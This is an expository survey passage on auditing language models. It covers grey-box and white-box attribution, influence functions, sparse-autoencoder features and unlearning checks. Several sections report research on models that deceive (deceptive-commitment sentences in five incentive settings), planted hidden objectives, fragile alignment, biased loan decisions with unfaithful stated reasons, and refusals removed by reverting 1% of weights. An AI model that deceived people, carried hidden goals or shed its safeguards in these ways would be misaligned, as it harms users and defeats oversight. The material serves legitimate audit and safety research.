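Reichherzer and colleagues show what an auditor can gain from a little more access. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens safely. An ordinary equality test is unsafe because its running time can leak information about the secret. The model typically never used one in 2,000 runs, either before or after the fine-tuning, so counting failures in that many runs couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Counting enough failures to tell took a few hundred thousand runs.

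Their method compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to each possible next word or word-piece. The difference shows which way the fine-tuning pushed the model. The researchers then push in the opposite direction, past the original model, until the mistake becomes common:

log *p*_α = log *p*_M + α(log *p*_M − log *p*_N) + *c*

Here *p*_M is the probability under the original model, *p*_N is the probability under the fine-tuned one, and *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the original. Higher values should make the mistake more frequent. At α = 4.5, it appeared in 124 of 1,024 runs. The researchers use those failures to calculate how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extend the line back to −1.

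In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate came within a factor of three of the rate measured directly. With about 1,000 graded runs and some ungraded ones, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. But it works only if the line stays roughly straight from a model that fails 12 per cent of the time to one that almost never fails. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a 10 per cent error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

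The auditor can do this with grey-box access, meaning access to the model's full output probabilities but not its weights. However, the auditor needs this access for two versions of the model, and the company may never have released the earlier one.

Other methods for estimating rare failures use the model's internals. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use internal representations to judge, partway through an answer, whether it is heading for a failure. They then devote more of their samples to the answers that are. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) aim to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They split a rare event into a series of likelier ones, so that a one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps with a one-in-ten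 chance each, and they search among activations instead of texts.

Parulekar and Liu tested their method only on models with one, two or four layers, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has. They counted it as a "failure" when the model produced a particular token (a word or part of a word). Their estimates can be biased because the method has to assume a distribution for the model's activations. They think a rival method may suit an audit for catastrophic failures better because it tends to overestimate the risk.

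All these methods need someone to specify the failure in advance. An auditor can't learn from a model's internals what should count as a failure, or how often the public will send the inputs that trigger it. A gradient search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe, since a better search might have found a failure. Casper and colleagues hope that a thorough understanding of a model's computations could justify predictions about whole classes of input, but they acknowledged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this for the most advanced models.

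### Building models to be audited

Sengupta and colleagues want developers to change how they build models. In their design, a model consists of modules that an auditor can inspect one at a time, and each internal unit represents only a few concepts. Audit hooks keep a permanent record of each decision and the components that produced it. Provenance tracking records where the model's internal representations came from. The design also lets someone edit one part to remove an unwanted behaviour without disturbing the rest.

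They expect others besides regulators to use this. A certification body could repeat the same internal tests on every new version, and an insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical parts are. In one example, an auditor checks that the components that detect bias become active for every demographic group. But that would be good evidence only if those components do detect bias and the model's decisions depend on them.

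The paper argues for a design but reports no experiment with a model built this way. It also acknowledges several obstacles. Studying a model's mechanisms takes a lot of computing and expert labour, and the tools don't yet scale to the largest models. The features researchers find can differ between training runs and between architectures, and several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Building a model to be readable may also make it less capable. Sengupta and colleagues suggest starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models.

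They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account of a model's workings turns out to be wrong under scrutiny. Yoo's experiment with audit reports written by a language model shows how easily that could happen. In 39 reports, the model was largely right about the policy but relied on internal readings from the wrong passage. Only three of those reports warned that the evidence was weak.

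Some of the record-keeping doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes records that link the approved version of a model to the version in use, along with its instructions, filters and other settings. After a complaint, an auditor could determine which version was running and whether it was operating within its approved scope. Such records would have helped with the election chatbots, where the dispute concerned instructions and filters that aren't in the weights. The records couldn't show which part of the model produced a false registration deadline.

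### Helpful, necessary or editable

The case for internal access combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that access to a model's internals helps auditors, the second is that auditors need it, and the third and most demanding is that overseers must be able to change the internals as well as read them.

The evidence that internal access helps is good. Casper and colleagues mainly conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow "substantially more scrutiny" than black-box access alone, so audits should have more access when people want more scrutiny. Their conclusion allows for audits that need less access, such as a comparison of selection rates. The work on rare failures also supports the claim that internal access helps, but for a narrower task.

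Yoo found that reviewers rated reports based on both internal readings and surface evidence as more useful than reports based on surface evidence alone (4.92 out of 5, compared with 4.68). But the reports with internal readings drew on about 23 pieces of evidence instead of three, so the benefit may have come from the quantity. They also misused evidence more often.

The claim that internal access is necessary has weaker support, except for particular questions. Casper and colleagues call it necessary for rigour, though not sufficient, but how much a rigorous audit must establish is partly a matter of definition. Sengupta and colleagues call interpretability a requirement for systems that people can audit and trust. Their argument shows why interpretability would be valuable, but the successful audits of face classifiers and hiring tools didn't depend on it.

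*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 144 papers published from 2021 to 2026 in the proceedings of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology. It concludes that audits of outputs systematically underestimate latent behaviour, meaning tendencies of the model that don't show up in ordinary tests. It therefore argues that evaluations must include probes, which are small models that predict a property from another model's activations.

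Some of the review's evidence supports the need for access to internals. Methods for making a model forget information, for example, often suppress the information but leave it recoverable. Other examples show that the tests were poor, but not that the auditor needed the internals. In one, a benchmark gave inflated scores because the model had seen the test material in training, which an auditor could learn from the training data. In another, automated testing found attacks that earlier tests had missed. The review also warns about probes, citing a paper in which a probe that seemed to distinguish kinds of reasoning was actually detecting the format of the task. It covers only one workshop and reports no new experiments.

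Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) make a stronger argument that internal access is necessary. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, they prove that no black-box test, even with unlimited queries, can certify that a model will still behave well after its next update, because two models can give the same answer to every question and still react differently to the same further training. They also deliberately made fragile versions of two small open models. One gave safe responses to 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test. After a single training step on 32 harmless examples, that fell to 8.5 per cent, while the ordinary version's score barely changed.

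Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such fragility is common in normal training. Their proof also concerns predictions made before a model is updated, and an auditor can always test the updated version. An auditor with permission to fine-tune a copy could try likely updates beforehand, but might choose the wrong ones. When the researchers updated the fragile model on maths problems instead, it still gave safe responses 92 per cent of the time. The proof therefore shows that queries are not enough to answer this question, but it doesn't show that any particular internal method would be.

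Requiring internal access for every audit would be expensive. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that auditors need computing power and technical expertise, and that looking for problems may not be worth the money. An auditor who has identified the relevant components in one model may also have to start again with the next. An employer with a simple screening tool could pay specialists to answer a question that 700 test applications would have answered.

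The claim that overseers must be able to change a model's internals has the least support. Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a test, which an auditor can run on a copy of the model. Sengupta and colleagues want editable parts so that someone can remove a bias from the model people use. But editing changes the model, so the earlier audit no longer fully covers it.

Edits to a model may not last either. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares 20 ways to govern AI models in use and finds that fine-tuning removes safeguards built into the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. If customers can fine-tune a model, they could also remove a correction ordered by a regulator.

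A regulator can hold a company to account in Bovens's sense without editing the model itself, by ordering the company to withdraw the model until it is repaired. Someone would still have to check that the company had removed the fault rather than just trained the model to pass the test that exposed it, and an auditor may well need to read the model's internals to do that.

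## Span-level hooks: tracing a piece of text to its cause

When a model gives a disputed answer, an auditor can look for the cause in the prompt, in the training data, or in the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. Some of these searches need full access to the model's internals, while others need only its outputs or only the training data.

### Deleting part of the prompt

The most direct way to find out whether a span of the prompt affected an answer is to delete the span and see what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure the change as a drop in log-probability:

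score(*s*) = log *p*(*A* | *P*) − log *p*(*A* | *P* without *s*)

Here *P* is the prompt, *s* is the span, and *A* is the model's original answer or a single phrase from it. The auditor has the model compute how probable *A* would have been, rather than generate a new answer.

Suppose a council's chatbot tells a tenant that applications close on 3 May. The model gave this sentence a probability of 0.60. If the auditor deletes one paragraph of the council's leaflet, the probability falls to 0.03, so that paragraph's score is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.03) ≈ 3.0. Deleting a different paragraph lowers the probability only to 0.55, for a score of about 0.09. The first paragraph is clearly the source. But the auditor reads it and finds that applications *open* on 3 May, so the chatbot's sentence misstates its source.

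Searching the leaflet for text that supports the chatbot's claim would have found nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. When no span has a positive score, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) treats the answer as coming from the model's training.

Deleting spans one at a time takes one run of the model per span, which is slow for a long prompt. In one example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 runs. They deleted a random selection of sentences each time, then fitted a simple model that predicts the answer's probability from the sentences that remain. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs can depend only on the accuracy the auditor wants, not on the prompt's length, provided the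 model's output is stable enough when parts of the prompt are deleted.

Random deletions also help when two passages contain the same information. If two paragraphs both give the deadline, deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both score close to zero. An auditor has to delete both together to see that they affect the answer, and random deletions sometimes do this.

Conversely, meaningless words can score highly. In an example from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), deleting the word "and" changed the model's next word from "complete" to "significant". When asked whether their responses depended on particular words in the prompt, models denied it for between 9.1 and 68.0 per cent of the words that had substantially shifted the response, depending on the model and the test. So an auditor can't replace the deletion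 test by asking the model, and can't treat every influential word as a reason for the answer.

The formula requires output probabilities, so an auditor needs grey-box access to use it. With black-box access, an auditor can run each version of the prompt many times and count how often the decision changes. Either way, the auditor needs the whole prompt, including any instructions the company added that the user can't see.

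### A refused loan

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used black-box tests to look for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear in the reasons it gives. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application, citing the debt-to-income ratio, but approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either case.

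Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. The average effect is much too large to be chance, but the reported significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. A single flip therefore proves little, so an auditor investigating one person's refusal has to repeat the test on that application.

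Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and blames the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. Her application also mentions that she volunteers at her parish church. An auditor submits four versions of it, 200 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the application | Refusals out of 200 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 70% |
| Debt lowered to a typical level | 126 | 63% |
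| Sentence about the church deleted | 60 | 30% |
| "Parish church" changed to "local library" | 64 | 32% |

Lowering the debt cuts the refusal rate by only seven points, which could be chance with 200 runs. Deleting the sentence about the church cuts it by 40 points, too large a drop to be chance. The library version shows that the model is reacting to the church and not to volunteering in general. The debt-to-income ratio may be a real concern, but it didn't cause this decision.

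The applicant could use these figures to contest the refusal, and a regulator could use them to demand an explanation from the bank. Arcuschin and colleagues advise treating such a result as grounds for further audit, not as a finding of discrimination, because an edit can change more than the auditor intended. Their automated search tests only the factors that a language model proposes, so it misses any others. When they planted 40 hidden biases in another model, the search found 34.

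A model's stated reasons can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers help people predict what the models will do. But in one failure it describes, much like the loan case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000, citing their occupation. It reversed the prediction when the person's race and marital status were changed, though its explanation had mentioned neither.

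A true reason can also be useless to the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applied for public housing in the United States. The family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. A language model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

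Arunkumar V tested seven sets of rules covering benefits and access to computer systems. In six of them, when a refusal had several grounds, correcting only one almost never reversed it. Deleting facts one at a time would mislead an auditor in such cases, because no single ground would appear to matter. Where the decision follows written rules, the auditor can avoid this by working out every ground for the refusal from the rules.

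### Matching an answer to training text

If the prompt doesn't explain an answer, the training data might. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a search tool for the open models of the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of these models, it searches all 3.2 billion documents of training data, or about 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest spans of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
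2. Keep the spans that are long and contain unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each span.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording matches the prompt and the whole answer.

The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool needs the complete training data but not the weights. A developer that won't hand over its data could still run the search for an auditor.

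Such a match could help a publisher with a copyright claim, because it would show that the company trained on a document containing the passage and that the model's answer repeats the passage word for word. But the model may have learned the passage from a different document. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a Tolkien-style story, and the words "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model could have learned such an ordinary sentence from many places. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents they retrieve as causes of the answer.

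An auditor who finds no exact match can't rule out copying either. If a model reproduces a program but renames its variables, each new name breaks the matching text into shorter pieces. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code altered in this way. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source.

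### Estimating what a training document changed

Influence functions are a way to estimate causes. The auditor wants to know how the probability of an answer would change if the company retrained the model without a particular document. Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model:

*I*(*z*, *a*) = ∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

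- *z* is the training document and *a* is the answer.
- *L* is the loss, here the negative log-probability of a text, so a low loss means that the model finds the text likely.
- ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the document's loss, a list with one slope for each weight. It shows how training on the document pushes the weights. ∇*L*(*a*) is the same for the answer.
- *H*, the Hessian, records how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the document's push into an estimated shift in the weights.
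- The raised ᵀ means that the final step multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has one weight, the document's slope is −2, the answer's slope is −3 and *H* is 4. The score is (−3) × (−2) ÷ 4 = 1.5. It is positive because raising the weight makes both texts more likely. Removing the document should therefore make the answer less likely. If *H* were 12, the rest of the training data would constrain the weight more tightly, and the score would fall to 0.5.

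An auditor needs white-box access to compute the gradients and outside-the-box access to get the training documents. Even with both, the score is approximate. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it with something simpler. The formula also assumes that training stopped at the lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens. And the quantity it estimates can change by chance when the same model is retrained.

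In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well the estimates work. They trained one model on the full training data and a second on the same data without the sentences that could teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If the first model got a question right and the second got it wrong, the removed sentences had probably made the difference, so a good influence method should rank them highest.

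For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the best result was 35 per cent. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the influence methods reached 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100 per cent.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the question. For the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences may well help a model learn the fact, but a rights holder who expects a share of the revenue for supplying that fact would probably object if most of the credit went to pages that never stated it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. They used small models, and the methods may behave differently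 on large ones. Until someone shows that the methods do better on large models, a regulator could use influence scores to choose which documents to examine, but not to divide royalties.

### Tracing an internal mechanism to its training data

Influence functions can trace a component of the model as well as an answer. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) restricts the formula's gradients to the weights of one component and replaces the answer's loss with a measure of how well that component performs its function.

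Chen and colleagues' main example is the induction head, a type of attention head that continues patterns. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. The researchers looked for the training data that produced these heads in four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters.

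They then checked the estimates by repeating part of the training. Leaving out up to 10 per cent of the data, chosen for its high influence scores, delayed or weakened the heads' development, and duplicating that data sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same amount of randomly chosen data made little difference. Much of the influential data was highly repetitive, such as LaTeX (a typesetting format) and XML (a format for structured data). The models were better at using earlier parts of a long text when the heads were stronger.

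This is much stronger evidence than an influence score alone, because the researchers changed the data and observed the result. But the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed the influential data or duplicated it. They even kept developing when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the data during the period in question. The influential documents changed how fast the heads formed, but none of them was necessary.

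After an incident, a regulator might want to find out which data gave a model a dangerous ability and order the developer to remove it. These results suggest that the ability could come back from other data. Someone would also have to identify the responsible component first, and Chen and colleagues chose one that researchers already understood well. The method requires access to the weights, gradients and training data, and checking its results requires the ability to retrain the model. Chen and colleagues could only inspect the highest-scoring data for models with one billion and seven billion parameters, because retraining them would have cost too much.

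### Finding the sentence that sets the course

An auditor can stop a model's written reasoning after any sentence and have the model continue from there many times. If most continuations from just after a sentence end badly, but few from just before it do, that sentence made a bad ending more likely. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this kind of test, with 100 continuations for each comparison, and found that the most important sentences were typically those in which the model made a plan or backtracked from an earlier step.

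Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used continuations to find where a model commits itself to deceiving someone. They built five settings in which deception pays but nobody tells the model to deceive:

- a card game in which players can lie about the cards they put down;
- a maze whose guide earns money for every instruction;
- an investment adviser who earns the most commission on the worst product;
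- a used-car seller who knows about the car's defects;
- a job candidate who can invent a better offer from elsewhere.

A program knows the true state of each setting, so it can label the outcome without human judgement. For each sentence *k* that they tested, Merrill and Srivastava kept the reasoning up to and including that sentence, sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share that ended in deception:

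*p̂*(*k*) = deceptive continuations ÷ 50

Δ*ₖ* = *p̂*(*k*) − *p̂*(*k* − 1)

If 12 of the 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 after it, the rate rises from 0.24 to 0.70, and Δ*ₖ* is 0.46. They counted any rise above 0.3 as a commitment to deceive. With 50 continuations, a rise of 0.3 is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it. To save computing, they tested only about 14 or 15 points in each piece of reasoning and concentrated on the stretch with the largest jump.

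They applied this to 100,000 pieces of reasoning from four open models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters. Among those that ended in deception, the share with a clear point of commitment ranged from 16.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. On average, that point came about three-fifths of the way through. An investigator therefore can't count on finding one decisive sentence. In the cases without a clear point, the risk of deception may have built up gradually or been high from the start, or the search may have missed the jump.

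The identified sentences made sense to people. A majority of human raters predicted deception in 26.1 per cent of cases when shown the reasoning up to just before the commitment, and in 78.7 per cent when also shown the next sentence.

Merrill and Srivastava then tested which parts of the model produce the deceptive sentence. They paired it with an honest sentence that the model had written from the same starting point. While the model processed the deceptive sentence, they replaced the values of selected attention heads with values from the honest one, over the whole span. Using only the card game, they chose the smallest set of heads whose replacement at least halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token. They then tried the same heads in the other four settings.

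The selected sets contained 0.8 to 8.3 per cent of each model's heads. In the other settings, replacing their values cut the deceptive sentence's probability by 30.7 to 77.3 per cent, depending on the model. Replacing the same number of random heads usually cut it by less than 15 per cent. So the selected heads help produce deceptive sentences in more than one kind of situation. For GPT-OSS-20B, however, a control that added a general "deceptive" pattern from unrelated examples also cut the probability by about half, so some of the effect in that model may not be specific to honest information.

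Making one sentence less likely doesn't make the outcome honest. When Merrill and Srivastava pushed the Qwen model's heads in the honest direction for the first 50 tokens after the starting point, the rate of deception fell only from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. They acknowledge that the model could return to deception later. Some of their labels are also crude. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

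An auditor can find the decisive sentence in a model's reasoning without the weights, but needs to read the full reasoning and have the model continue from partway through it. Companies may not offer either to the public. Replacing numerical values inside the model requires de facto white-box access. An inquiry into an incident would also need the original log and the same version of the model. With these, it could establish whether the harmful outcome was already likely when the model began to reason or became likely only after a later step, such as reading a web page.

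The decisive sentence may still be misleading. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways written reasoning can differ from the computation behind it. For example, the model may be justifying a conclusion it has already reached, or hiding information in its wording. According to the paper, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this.

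In the loan case, the decisive sentence might well be "The debt-to-income ratio is too high", because the model nearly always refuses the loan once it has written that. But the application's mention of the church may be what made the model likely to write that sentence, and an auditor would learn this only by deleting the mention and running the model again.

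## Parameter-level hooks: finding and changing behaviour inside the model

An auditor can show that the model reacts to the parish church by deleting any mention of it from a loan application. To find out what in the model causes the reaction, and whether it can be removed, the auditor has to work with the model's activations and weights.

### Breaking activations into features

A language model's activations for a single word are a list of numbers, several thousand of them even in a small model. Reading the list one number at a time doesn't work well, because the unit behind each number often responds to several unrelated things. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing behaviour inside models, explains that a model represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across many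 units, and the directions overlap slightly.

Researchers recover these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations *h* as a sum:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature for the current word. The dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, but training forces nearly all their strengths to zero for any one word. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

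Suppose the hiring tool reaches the word "netball" in a CV, and only two features are active: "women's sport" with strength 4 and "team leadership" with strength 2. To test whether the first feature lowers the applicant's score, the auditor subtracts its contribution, 4*f*₁, from the activations and lets the model finish. If the score rises, the feature was lowering it. If the score stays the same, the feature was active but didn't affect the score. The label could still be wrong, for example if the feature responds to school activities in general. In that case, an auditor who saw the score rise would have found a real cause but misnamed it.

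### A reference atlas for new models

An auditor would normally have to train and label a new dictionary for every model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose doing most of this work once. They trained a shared dictionary of 65,536 features on four open models and used it to examine a fifth:

1. Run the four reference models on a text and compute the strengths of the shared features, *z*.
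2. Run the new model on the same text and record its activations, *h*.
3. Fit a matrix *D* that predicts *h* from *z* as closely as possible. The features keep the labels they already have.
4. Subtract the prediction, which leaves a residual *r* = *h* − *Dz*, and train a small new dictionary on *r*.

The labelled features show how the new model resembles the other four, and the residual contains whatever can't be explained by those four. Wu and Che did this once with Mistral as the new model and once with Qwen. The atlas left large residuals, with 59 per cent of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73 per cent in Qwen's.

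Wu and Che tested whether the residual would expose a hidden objective by giving each model extra training. One version promoted a fictional dessert brand, another argued for Ptolemy's astronomy, and a third slipped in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how well they separated transcripts that showed the planted behaviour from those that didn't. The right feature ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the first relevant feature ranked 12th in an ordinary dictionary trained on that model alone and ninth in a dictionary trained on a pair of models.

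That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an auditor who read the top dozen features would have found the objective with any of the three. The ranking also requires transcripts in which the behaviour already appears, and anyone reading those would have noticed the dessert.

The atlas is more useful for testing causes. When Wu and Che subtracted the six most relevant residual directions while the model was writing, the planted behaviour fell from 100 per cent of answers to none. Subtracting them only while the model read the prompt had no effect. Answers to unrelated questions were free of the planted behaviour both before and after the subtraction, so this control couldn't detect other damage. Wu and Che acknowledge that the subtraction can make answers generic, and they treat it as a diagnosis rather than a repair.

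They also found a group of features in Qwen's residual that they hadn't planted, concerning emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Subtracting this group cut the share of political prompts that Qwen declined from 100 to 64 per cent, and the share of its answers on social issues that stressed law and order from 100 to 42 per cent. An auditor who reported this would have to add that Western developers had trained all four reference models, because the same features might have counted as normal if the panel had included models more like Qwen. A fault common to every reference model would also never appear in the residual.

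### Tracing a change to particular weights

Activations show how a model processes one text. To find the source of a lasting behaviour, an auditor can compare two versions of the model. Suppose a hiring model treated men and women alike until an employer fine-tuned it on past decisions. The auditor would want to know which of the changed weights cause the unequal treatment.

Testing them one at a time isn't enough, because weights act in combination, and testing every combination of *n* groups of weights would take 2ⁿ runs. Arora and colleagues train a ranking instead. Their method builds hybrids of the two versions:

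*θ* = *θ*_old + *α*(*θ*_new − *θ*_old)

For each group of weights, *α* = 1 keeps the new value and *α* = 0 restores the old one. The method scores every group. At each step, it chooses at random how many of the highest-scoring groups get one value of *α*, and gives the rest the other. A second model grades the resulting hybrid's answers, and the method adjusts the scores to bring those answers closer to the behaviour the researchers asked for. Because the number of groups varies between steps, the method produces a single ranking in which the top 2 per cent includes the top 1 per cent.

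Arora and colleagues tried this on two open Llama models, looking for the weights behind the models' refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that safety training had added. In the eight-billion-parameter model, restoring 1 per cent of the weights to their earlier values removed most of the refusals. The model's score on a maths test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5 per cent, and its instruction-following score fell from 74.7 to 71.7 per cent. Using an older attribution method to select the 1 per cent sent the instruction-following score down to 47.5 per cent.

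The method therefore separated one behaviour from the model's general abilities fairly cleanly. This doesn't show that the behaviour is stored only in those weights, because the search may have found just one of several ways to disable it. An auditor can more safely conclude that a safeguard is fragile if it disappears with 1 per cent of the weights. The comparison also needs the weights of both versions, and a developer may not have kept the older one or may not want to share it.

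### Steering, editing and unlearning

Steering adds a direction *d* to the activations while the model runs:

*h′* = *h* + *γd*

The number *γ* sets the steering strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. The aim is to guarantee that steering changes this behaviour, and nothing else, while it is on. When Wu and Che used atlas features to steer their two models towards caution, the share of harmful test requests refused rose from 28 to 58 per cent for Mistral and from 74 to 98 per cent for Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests, though with a sample of that size the true refusal rate could still be about 3 per cent. Merrill and Srivastava's attempt to steer a model away from deception had a smaller effect. Researchers also use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

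Steering does not change a model's weights, so an overseer can reverse it immediately. But this also means that it gives no protection when someone runs a copy of the model without it.

Editing changes the weights themselves. A simple edit to a weight matrix *W* adds the product of two lists of numbers:

*W′* = *W* + *uv*ᵀ, so that *W′x* = *Wx* + *u*(*v* · *x*)

Here *x* is the input to that part of the model, *v* is the pattern that should trigger the edit, and *u* is the change in the output. The edit shifts the output by *u* times *v* · *x*, which is 0 if *x* doesn't contain the pattern at all and 1 if *x* matches it fully. The editor wants the change to last, and to apply to every input that involves the targeted behaviour and no others. But directions inside a model overlap, so an unrelated input might have *v* · *x* = 0.1 and receive a tenth of the change. Only further testing can show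 whether that does any harm, and the editor has to guess which inputs to test.

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, for instance because someone has demanded its deletion. Ideally, the result is the same model the developer would have got by retraining from scratch without the data. Retraining a large model costs too much, so developers use shortcuts. They train the model to find the unwanted text less likely, continue training it on everything else, or push its activations for the unwanted text in a neutral direction. Most of these methods are heuristic, meaning nobody has proved how close they come to retraining.

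A regulator may care less about particular documents than about what a model can do, such as provide knowledge that would help a criminal. Even deleting the documents perfectly may not remove an ability the model can learn from other sources. The attention heads that Chen and colleagues studied kept developing after the researchers removed the most influential training data.

### Whether a capability is gone or only hidden

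Fine-tuning, which can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden, can also test whether unlearning has worked.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget some invented biographies, and it now answers 5 per cent of questions about them correctly. An auditor briefly trains a copy on text that never mentions these people, and the copy then answers 60 per cent correctly. The answers can't have come from the new text, so the model must have retained them. If the new text does contain related material, the auditor also needs to give the same extra training to a control model that never saw the biographies. If the first model improves much faster than the control, it probably still had some of the information.

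*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) cites studies, including work by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in which a little retraining on unrelated text brought back supposedly forgotten facts. In other studies, asking the question in another language was enough.

If the test brings the knowledge back, the knowledge was hidden, but a failure to recover it doesn't firmly show that it was gone, because a different training set might have worked. Similarly, only some kinds of further training broke Bakman and colleagues' fragile models.

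### Information left in the activations

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for retained information directly. They applied several unlearning methods to language models that had learned about fictitious authors, and recorded the activations for the same texts before and after unlearning. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether a text belonged to the set the model was supposed to forget. Other researchers train similar probes to detect lying.

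Goel and colleagues divide the information that the original model's activations, *B*, carry about the answer, *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *B*) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

The residual part is the information shared by both versions' activations. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. The table gives the results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. "Forget quality" is a standard score for how closely the model's outputs resemble those of a model trained without the data, and the best score is 1.

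| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the unwanted text less likely (gradient ascent) | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| The same, while training on the remaining data | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Treat the unwanted text as a bad answer (NPO) | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| A simpler version of NPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Redirect the activations (RMU) | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrain from scratch | 1.00 | 0.002 |

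The figure for the retrained model makes it unlikely that the probes merely detected a difference in subject or style between the two sets of texts. They would have detected that difference in the retrained model too.

Tests of outputs can also rank unlearning methods in the wrong order. On a Gemma model, NPO scored higher than RMU for forget quality (0.73 against 0.56) but left more of the information in the model (0.23 bits against 0.07). The amount left was also a better predictor of whether later fine-tuning would restore the information, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a leading test based on output probabilities.

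The method can only underestimate the residual information, so a high figure is a good reason to reject a claim of deletion, but a low one doesn't confirm it. Goel and colleagues call white-box access a prerequisite for a trustworthy audit of this kind. But their measurement uses only the activations of the two versions, which a developer could supply without handing over the weights.

### Certificates and measured leakage

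Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested whether such guarantees hold up. A method is certified if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + *δ*

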